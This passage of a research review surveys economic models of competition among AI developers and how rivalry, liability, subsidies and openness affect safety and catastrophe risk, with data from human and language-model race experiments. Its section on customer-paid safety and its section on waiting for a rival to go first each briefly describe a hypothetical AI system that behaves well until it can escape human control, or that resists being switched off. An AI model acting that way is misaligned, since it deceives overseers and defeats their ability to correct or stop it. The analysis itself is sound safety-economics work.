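$$v = Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The first term is $Nr$ because each developer counts only one $N$th of the hazard it adds, so the hazard must fall $N$ times as much to persuade it to wait. The second term is the effect of the contest for the commercial prize, where $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner and $\kappa$ measures how much arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning. With three developers, $\pi=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.075$, the terms are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent a month. Their sum, about 8.3 per cent, is 33 times what the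 common rule requires.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

With the 5 per cent safety share, the common rule gives a risk of 5.8 per cent. If every developer spent 25 per cent on safety instead, the risk would be 4.1 per cent under the common rule and 53.6 per cent under racing. Racing developers would use part of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent.

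A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt. Progress resumes mainly because computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the developers do, making it nearly 3,000 times larger after 69 months. Developers that had almost stopped improving their AI systems might not keep buying chips at that rate.

#### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

In Gan's baseline, removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if developers have already learned to count all the hazard they cause. The average of the two is 65 per cent. The order matters because the contest and developers' neglect of the hazard multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to every private reason for speed, including the prize,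 as one that counts all of it.

These percentages depend on a speed that Gan assumed. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose $\kappa$ to make this their best choice rather than estimating it from how customers or investors behave. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this fast, but it cannot establish that they will.

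The result changes a lot with $\kappa$. At half the fitted value, the developers take 29 months and the risk falls to 49 per cent, while at twice the value they take less than 15 months and the risk is 81 per cent. At the fitted value, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a seven-week lead, the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, improves them by about 13 per cent. The effect of a seven-week lead seems small enough to be plausible, but nobody has measured it.

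The results also depend on the risk of catastrophe at full speed. If that risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest then closes 69 per cent of the gap if it comes first, 20 per cent if it comes second and 44 per cent on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of $\kappa$ makes a 50 per cent research share the best choice, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would make developers go faster than that. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates are not directly comparable with Gan's figure, which assumes a full-speed takeoff, but his main calibration may not apply to the views of many researchers.

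#### Two, three or five developers

In Gan's model, the risk of disaster is 53 per cent with two racing developers, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. With one developer, the formula reduces to $r$, the same as under the common rule, so the risk would be about 6 per cent. Most of the increase comes with the first rival, as in the toy model. The risk is the same with four developers as with five because in both cases they already put all the computing power they can into capability research.

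The baseline also assumes that each developer's contribution to the danger shrinks as the number of developers grows, so an extra developer adds no danger at a given speed. Gan also tried assuming that every developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Each may then slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one developer to five.

These comparisons do not describe a merger very well. When Gan changes the number of developers, each one keeps the same computing power, whereas two merging companies would combine their chips and might move faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer because they divide a fixed pool of resources, but a new competitor may bring money and chips that are new to the industry.

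#### One careful developer

A developer that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a believable promise to do so, but judging by Gan's figures, this effect is not enough.

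In some models, rivals can observe one another and respond over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms can then hold back without a binding rule if the danger is high enough.

#### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, perfect openness slows developers as much as a common rule does. If every developer publishes each capability finding immediately, nobody can get ahead, so research no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research also moves the whole industry forward and raises the danger for all in the same proportion. A developer deciding whether to go faster therefore weighs the full increase in danger against the benefit of arriving sooner, as it would if it owned the whole industry.

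Real publication is slower and less complete. If developers publish four months late, the fitted value of $\kappa$ implies that the lead multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.35, so part of the contest returns. Developers may also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever developers do publish. Releasing a model's weights does not meet Gan's condition either, because the weights do not reveal all the research behind them. The contest model also leaves out misuse.

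### Computing prices and subsidies

Real developers buy their computing power, so governments and cloud companies can influence them through prices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with a model in which each developer divides its computing power between safety and performance:

$$s=A X_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}, \qquad p=B X_p^{\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, and $p$ is the performance of its AI. $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the computing power it devotes to safety and performance, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly extra computing power improves them, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The most important quantity is $\theta$, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

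If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety odds change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the odds fall by 16 per cent if $\theta=1.5$, because the added performance reduces safety more than the added safety spending improves it. If $\theta=0.5$, the odds rise by 19 per cent. For two identical developers, making computing power more expensive therefore reduces the risk only when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$.

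Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues find that extra resources can make developers either safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that the effect depends on how well safety research keeps up with performance, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it depends on the number of firms. A government would need to know both before it could predict the effect of a tax on computing power.

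Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk close to zero. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can win easily and use its cheap computing power for safety. Such a subsidy is another way to concentrate development, and it works because the prize has a fixed size, so the developer gains nothing from performing better than it needs to win. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk instead.

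The risk also depends on which developer gets help. If better performance makes safety much harder, helping a weaker developer catch up encourages both to cut corners, so it is usually better to help the stronger one. Helping the more cautious developer usually reduces risk if it thinks safety is much harder than its rival thinks it is, but often increases risk if it is only somewhat more cautious. A government that chose a national champion for being slightly more careful could therefore make the race more dangerous.

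### Unequal rivals

The number of developers is most informative when they are equally capable, and the real ones are not. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. Adding a developer near the bottom of Epoch AI's table would therefore not affect the winner's safety, but a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would put the new company about 6 points ahead of Google and give it more room to be careful.

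But a large lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker state does not cut corners and the race is safer than a close one. If they are very hostile and the weaker state is fairly capable, it may cut corners because it has no other way to win. In that case, the risk falls when it catches up. This is less of a worry among American companies than between the United States and China, where a merger that increased the American lead could encourage China to cut corners.

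Safer technology can also lead these states to deploy versions they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that this sometimes cancels the benefit of the improvement. Similarly, if safety research becomes more productive than in Gan's baseline, his racing developers go faster, which offsets 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

### Safety that customers pay for

In most of these models, safety slows a developer down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this for some decisions, such as delaying a release for more testing. It also finds little evidence about how well the leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over time.

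Safety can also help a developer compete. Jensen and colleagues allow $\theta$ to be negative, so that better performance makes safety easier, and give self-driving cars as an example of a product that customers will not buy unless it is safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to prevent many kinds of accident, because making a model more reliable both improves the product and prevents accidents. But it argues that companies still neglect research into rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

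More competitors could thus reduce the accidents that customers notice while raising the risk of a catastrophe that no customer can see coming. An AI system that gives wrong medical advice loses customers before regulators have to act, but one that behaves well until it can escape human control gives customers no reason to leave beforehand.

### What outsiders lose by waiting

Gan's common rule maximises the developers' combined profit, so it leaves out what other people gain from AI. His slow path takes 51 months longer than the race, so if advanced AI cured a common disease, people would wait more than four years longer for the cure.

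A society that cared about everybody would keep waiting as long as the extra safety outweighed what people lost through the delay. At racing speed in Gan's baseline, another month raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8.3 per cent of its current value. Racing would therefore be right for society only if each month of delay destroyed about 8.3 per cent of what the world stood to gain from AI, which seems far too high. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent, the figure falls to 1.7 per cent a month, or a little under a fifth of the total value in a year. People who expect enormous medical and economic benefits from AI might accept that figure. If a catastrophe would also destroy what people already have, delay would have to destroy even more value to justify racing.

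The same reasoning can make the common rule too slow. The rule is based on a loss of only 0.25 per cent for each month of delay. If the true loss to society were 2.75 per cent, the best research share in Gan's baseline would be 3.1 per cent instead of 0.06, and society would accept a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe in return for earlier benefits. A single developer that cared only about profit would choose the slower path.

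## When do rivals hold back instead of rushing?

In most of the models above, developers mainly choose how fast to go, and competition makes them go faster. Real companies can also test a system before releasing it, watch what happens to a rival that releases first, or slow down in the hope that the rival will too. In models that include these choices, rivals may rush, wait too long, or hold back as much as a single cautious owner would.

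### Release now or test first?

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a monopolist that has a new AI system and two periods to sell it. A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period, and all other amounts are multiples of that profit. An unsafe system causes a disaster in the period of its release. The monopolist then pays a liability $L$ and withdraws the system.

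The monopolist can release immediately, or it can spend the first period testing and release in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. The test never gives a false alarm, but it catches an unsafe system only with probability $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is the chance that the system is unsafe and $\delta$ is the weight of second-period profits, the expected profits are

$$\text{release now: } (1-\lambda)(1+\delta)-\lambda L$$

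$$\text{test first: } \delta\left[(1-\lambda)-\lambda(1-\beta)L\right]$$

Suppose the liability is 4, both periods count equally and the system has a 22 per cent chance of being unsafe. Releasing now is worth 0.68. Testing first is worth 0.78 if the test is perfect, but only 0.43 if it catches 60 per cent of unsafe systems. The monopolist therefore waits only if the test catches at least 89 per cent of unsafe systems. Whenever both periods count equally and the test catches fewer than half of unsafe systems, the company either releases at once or never releases, so the test doesn't affect its decision.

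Society's calculation has the same form but different amounts. A safe system also brings consumers a benefit $C$ in each period, and a disaster costs society $D$, of which the company pays only $L$. The company's decision matches society's when

$$L=\frac{D}{1+C}$$

The right liability is less than the full harm because the company does not receive the full benefit. If a disaster costs 12 and consumers gain 2, the right liability is 4. Suppose that the test is perfect and the system has a 15 per cent chance of being unsafe. Society and a company liable for 4 would then both prefer an immediate release, but a company liable for the full 12 would wait.

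The formula also works for the earlier example of a $1,000 billion disaster. Other people gained three times as much from an immediate release as the developers did, so $C$ is 3 and the right liability is $250 billion instead of $50 billion. Releasing now would then be worth $5 billion to the developers and testing first would be worth $5.75 billion, so they would test.

### Two companies with the same choice

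Choi and colleagues then add a competitor. If both companies release at the same time, they split the market equally. If one releases early and its system proves safe, that company keeps more than half of the market after the other releases. The two systems may also share faults, since developers use similar methods. A correlation of 0 between the systems' safety means that knowing whether one is safe doesn't help predict whether the other is, and a correlation of 1 means that both are safe or both are unsafe.

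If the numbers are the same as before, with a perfect test and a correlation of 0.5, a company that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 0.10, because its expected profit is 0.78 and its expected liability is 0.88. If both release, they share the sales and the liability, so each expects to lose 0.05. They learn nothing from releasing that they would not have learned from the test. Their combined profit is therefore highest if both wait.

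Releasing early can still pay because of the first-mover advantage. This matters only if both systems are safe, since otherwise there is no contest for customers in the second period. Both are safe with probability

$$(1-\lambda)^2+\rho\lambda(1-\lambda)=0.694$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. If the first mover keeps 75 per cent of the market instead of 50, the expected gain is $0.694\times 0.25=0.174$. If it keeps 60 per cent, the gain is 0.069. The table gives one company's total expected profit in each case.

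| This company | Its rival | First mover keeps 75% | First mover keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| Releases early | Waits | 0.506 | 0.402 |
| Waits | Releases early | 0.259 | 0.363 |
| Releases early | Releases early | 0.383 | 0.383 |

When the first mover keeps 75 per cent, each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both rush and earn 0.383 each, although each would have earned 0.433 if both had waited.

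When the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market, each company does best by copying its rival, so both will wait or both will rush, depending on what they expect of each other. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush to fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait could prevent it, but not at 75 per cent, where a company would rush even if it were certain that its rival would wait. With these numbers, a race becomes possible at about 57 per cent and unavoidable at about 64.

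Rivals are more likely to race when their systems are more similar. If a company's own system turns out safe, a similar rival's is probably safe too, so an early lead is more likely to be useful. If the first mover keeps 65 per cent, its gain is 0.091 when the risks are unrelated, which is too small to force a race, and 0.117 when they are identical, which is large enough.

The way the model divides liability also encourages the race. When both companies release, each serves half of the market and so pays only half of the full liability if its system is unsafe. This assumption fits a faulty product, which does more damage when it has more users, but an AI system that escaped human control might do its full damage with hardly any customers. If each company had to pay the full liability for its own unsafe system, two early releases would leave each with a loss of about 0.06. Only one company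 would rush at a market share of 75 per cent, and neither would at 60 per cent.

### Waiting for somebody else to go first

The opposite failure, in which rivals hold back, occurs when tests are poor and one rival's release reveals what the tests missed. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe. Tests catch 70 per cent of unsafe systems, the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market, and the liability is still 4.

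If both companies release early, each earns 0.10. If only one does, the other can watch and enter only once it knows for certain that the design is safe, then take 40 per cent of the market. The company that waits earns 0.28 on average, while the one that went first expects to lose 0.08. Each therefore waits for the other to go first, and each earns only 0.044.

A company may also wait for its rival to fail. Even if the two systems share no faults, an unsafe rival has to leave the market, and the company that waited may then get all the customers. Waiting is most attractive when failure is likely and the first mover has little advantage.

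Choi and colleagues call such waiting insufficient entry because entry falls short of the joint-profit benchmark, but waiting may still be right for society. In the example with shared faults, if consumers gain 2 from a safe system in each period, it is better for society that both companies wait whenever the harm from a disaster would exceed about 14. Choi and colleagues show that nobody should release early if the harm is large enough and future benefits do not count for much more than present ones.

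Learning from a rival's release is also useful only if people can stop the harm it causes. The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that resists being switched off or an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

In cases where a disaster costs the company just one period's profit, Choi and colleagues find that the main danger shifts from racing to excessive waiting as the risk rises. Above a risk of about 73 per cent, no company wants to release early, whether they compete or cooperate. Below a risk of two-thirds, a larger first-mover advantage moves companies from waiting towards racing. Greater similarity between the companies' systems generally worsens whichever failure is present.

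Better testing does not always help, because it gives each company more reason to wait but makes any race that still happens more wasteful, as companies skip tests that would have worked. Choi and colleagues suggest instead reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance through public support for open models, and giving academics more computing power so that researchers try more varied approaches. They favour regulating risky releases directly if governments can do little about either.

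### Rivals that can see each other slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for frontier developers to pace their work. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any moment and see the other's progress.

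The danger depends on a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. The threshold rises at a steady speed, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable of the two companies is at or below it. Once that company is above it, a disaster may strike at any time and end both companies' profits for good. In this model, pacing means staying level with the threshold, and racing means developing at top speed.

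To see how the companies decide, suppose that developing at top speed raises a company's own profits by 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 per cent. The threshold rises at half of top speed, and the danger above it is constant.

- If both companies race, profits grow by 10 per cent a year ($40-30$). If both pace, they grow by 5 per cent. Racing together therefore adds 5 points of growth, which is worthwhile for them only if the danger is below 5 per cent a year.
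- A company whose rival always races faces a different choice. Racing instead of pacing adds 20 points to its own growth ($40-20$), and the rival takes the same 30 points either way. It therefore keeps racing unless the danger exceeds 20 per cent a year.

The two limits are $(1-g)(a-b)$ and $(1-g)a$, where $g$ is the speed of the threshold as a fraction of top speed, $a$ is the growth from a company's own development, and $b$ is the loss from its rival's development. These limits divide the model into three regions.

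| Danger above the threshold, in this case | What the companies can keep doing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not pacing |
| 5% to 20% a year | Either, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle region, both companies would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. They can sustain it if each paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. A company that breaks away gains a temporary lead but then faces the danger of a permanent race.

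High risk encourages companies to hold back because a disaster would also destroy the profits of the company that caused it. In the top region, a company that is ahead would rather pause at the threshold than keep racing, even if its rival is still racing to catch up. The danger depends only on the leader, so the leader can remove it by slowing down, at least until the rival draws level.

Faster safety progress makes it easier for companies to hold back, because they give up less growth by staying safe. If the threshold rose at 90 per cent of top speed, the limits in the example would fall to 1 and 4 per cent a year. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers responded to more productive safety research by going faster.

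These results depend on the favourable assumptions that safety progress comes from outside and requires nothing from either company, and that a company that is behind creates no danger, however careless it is. The companies must also start close enough to the threshold. If they start far above it, they would have to pause for a long time while safety caught up, and their existing systems would remain dangerous during the pause. They may then prefer to keep racing, even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing.

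#### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell to the public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore considers a case where a company's rival sees its progress only when the company deploys the result. In the paper's example, a company that secretly raced for a year while its rival held back would gain a lead equal to six months of development at top speed. The rival could then race too, but it could not catch up.

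Pacing can withstand a longer delay when the danger is greater. If companies discount future profits by 20 per cent a year, the paper's formulas give a maximum delay of about five months when the danger is 6 per cent a year, and about 28 months when it is 10 per cent. Below 5 per cent, pacing fails even with a very short delay. Above 20 per cent, it withstands any delay, because each company would pace out of self-interest.

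This gives developers a reason to let outsiders follow their internal research. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, could place staff inside each company and report its progress before deployment. Rivals could then respond sooner, so a company would gain a smaller lead by speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when nobody knew anyone's capability, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot punish a rival for speeding up.

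### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. In his model, the first of two rivals to deploy AGI takes a prize worth $V$, after spending $I$. The system is safe with probability $p$. If it is unsafe, each rival loses $R$, whichever of them deployed it. When the winner takes everything, the expected results are

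$$\text{deploy first: } pV-(1-p)R-I$$

$$\text{let the rival deploy: } -(1-p)R$$

A rival faces the same possible disaster whether it deploys first or lets the other deploy, so the disaster cancels when it compares the two options. Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and each rival would lose 1,000 in a disaster. Deploying first is worth −130 and letting the other deploy is worth −200. If each would lose 10,000 instead, the values are −1,930 and −2,000. Deploying first is better by 70 in both cases, even though neither rival would deploy if it were alone.

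Tan and Fudenberg and Koh disagree about what happens when one side waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway, so waiting cannot reduce the danger. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability $q$, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both sides get nothing. Deploying first is then better only if

$$pV-I>(1-q)(1-p)R$$

If $q$ is 1, the disaster doesn't affect the decision, as Tan says. But if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will also hold back, a disaster in which each side would lose more than 3,500 is enough to deter deployment.

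Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. In a standoff, a country that does not attack can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He thinks AGI is different because the race is already under way and each side expects the other to keep racing. He contrasts this situation with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first-mover advantage.

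*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes Tan's situation as a special case. If two companies are equally advanced and one is certain to race, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racing company sets the frontier. The danger does affect a company's decision when it is ahead or when its rival would respond to restraint. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how rivals behave. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one developer almost stops.

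The prospect of a larger disaster can speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a developer believes its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70 per cent chance. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, this belief adds 100 units to the value of deploying first. If it would do 10,000, the belief adds 1,000. The people who worry most about catastrophe may then race hardest, even though at least one side must be wrong about whose system is safer.

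Tan is also less optimistic about openness when a race is nearly over. If monitoring confirms that a rival is years from success, the leader has time to be careful. But a rival that learns the leader is about to win may deploy an unsafe system before it loses everything. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final winner, since a company that falls behind can keep earning and catch up later.

### Liability that a company pays in advance

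Liability breaks the symmetry in Tan's model because only the developer that deploys has to pay it. But a disaster could bankrupt that developer or leave no courts to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money before deployment, either with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

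The deposit would have to be $2R$ to make the decision match the rivals' joint interests, since each would lose $R$ in a disaster. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the losses from a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit can still change a particular decision. In the example with a prize of 100, a deposit of more than 350 would deter deployment, although the full rule requires 2,000. The same deposit might not be enough if the prize were larger.

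In Tan's equations, the developer pays only if its system proves unsafe, but the penalty he proposes depends on whether the system has a certificate. The two match only if certifiers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. If they often approve dangerous systems, a developer could deploy one and keep its deposit.

Sharing the prize gives rivals less reason to rush, even if none of them predicts a disaster. In the case above, which is like Tan's example, the loser would need about 49 per cent of the prize for the race to match the rivals' joint interest, so a modest payment would not be enough.

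### Companies that build on somebody else's model

Many companies that sell AI products use a model from a frontier developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one such developer and several competing companies that pay for access to its model. In one example, the companies are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Each agency can reduce these accidents with extra training, and the developer can make the model safer for all of them.

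Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Taking those customers raises the agency's own profit but not the industry's. In Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies whose services are moderately good substitutes for one another ($\gamma=0.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one agency's accident costs raises its own profit 2.3 times as much as it raises the agencies' combined profit.

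More competition can still reduce total safety, because each agency then has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, going from two agencies to five lowers the level of safety each chooses to pay for by about 17 per cent, unless the developer does the work for them.

The developer has a weaker incentive than the agencies to invest in safety. In the basic model, it does not pay for accidents and benefits from safety only through higher access fees. Its customers keep part of the value it creates, so it may invest too little even though a single improvement would help all of them. If it has the same bargaining power as its customers and charges flat subscriptions, it captures half of the value. In one case where the agencies also do their own safety training, the developer then does only a quarter of the training that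 would maximise combined profit.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards for either side do not reduce total investment in safety and can raise it. Larger fines for accidents can also raise it. But if the standards are too strict, the agencies may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market.

The model excludes catastrophic risks, and its main version has only one frontier developer, so it does not show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes their AI systems safer. It does suggest that competition among the companies' customers is an unreliable substitute.

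### Conditions that lead to rushing or restraint

The table lists how each condition affects rivals in these models. Several of the effects depend on the other conditions as well.

| Condition | Rivals tend to rush when | Rivals tend to hold back when | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | The first to release keeps most of the market or the whole prize | A company that arrives late can still win a large share | Choi and colleagues; Tan |
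| Who bears the harm | Outsiders bear most of it, or both rivals suffer equally and each expects the other to deploy anyway | The company that releases an unsafe system pays for it, or a disaster would end both companies' profits and each responds to the other's restraint | Choi and colleagues; Tan; *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
| Correlation between systems | Systems are similar and the first-mover advantage is large | Systems are similar, tests are poor and the first-mover advantage is small, so each waits to learn from the other | Choi and colleagues |
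| Quality of testing | Tests miss too much to be worth waiting for, or the first-mover advantage outweighs the benefit of good tests | Tests catch most unsafe systems and the first-mover advantage is small | Choi and colleagues |
| Visibility of rivals | Companies can hide their progress for a long time, or a losing rival sees that the leader is about to win | Each company quickly sees the other speed up and can respond | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*; Tan |

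## Do people and AI companies cut safety when they compete?

Anyone who models an AI race has to make an assumption about how developers respond to rivals. Researchers have begun to test such assumptions in laboratory games. The companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026 provides less controlled but more realistic evidence.

### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 of them finished. They played in pairs. Each player ran a technology company racing for "technological supremacy" and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. The instructions did not mention AI. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth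 round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned points in every round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe therefore earned 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

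The next table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds and gives one player's expected points.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

In the two riskier versions, players do much worse when both race than when both hold back. But a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it adds little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

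From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a separate measure of each person's taste for risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The higher rate in the 10 per cent version is hard to interpret because the researchers added that version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

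They then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was imitation. After a rival's unsafe choice, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other variables the analysis included. In a version that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that falling behind encourages unsafe play, and that a player's position matters more than the level of risk. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 26 per cent lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant ($p=0.048$), and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further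 ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

Players who fall behind also have a financial reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a player who is certain to lose can earn an extra 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. Unlike in the game, a real developer that is losing a race could still cause a disaster.

The experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because the researchers varied the risk but not the competition, and every player had a rival. Since Unsafe paid more in every round, some people would probably have chosen it even if playing alone.

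A company could be less careful than a player because an AI accident can hurt outsiders, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it. But a company could also be more careful, because the players had no staff, regulators or reputation to worry about and were playing for a bonus of £5 at most.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 per cent of choices by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 56 per cent by the human players and 83 per cent by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People also varied much more than most of the models. The paper sorts the games into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95 per cent of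 GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

A model that often chooses Safe has not necessarily weighed the risks. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The larger models may do better, but their choices in the game do not show whether they understood it.

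Instructions strongly affected how the models played. Among models tested with a full range of personalities, changing the assigned personality from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. A company using such a model to help plan its releases would get roughly the level of caution it asked for.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with two small OpenAI models.

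| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Points per round if all choose Safe | Points per round if all choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. But the experiment is a poor test of whether an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players. If all five players in a group choose Safe, they each lose points every round. The experiment also had only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and no matching two-player races. Pham and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of group size.

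The two experiments suggest that people tend to respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own. Two leading AI companies have written a similar response into their safety policies.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Critical models need safeguards even during development.

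Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

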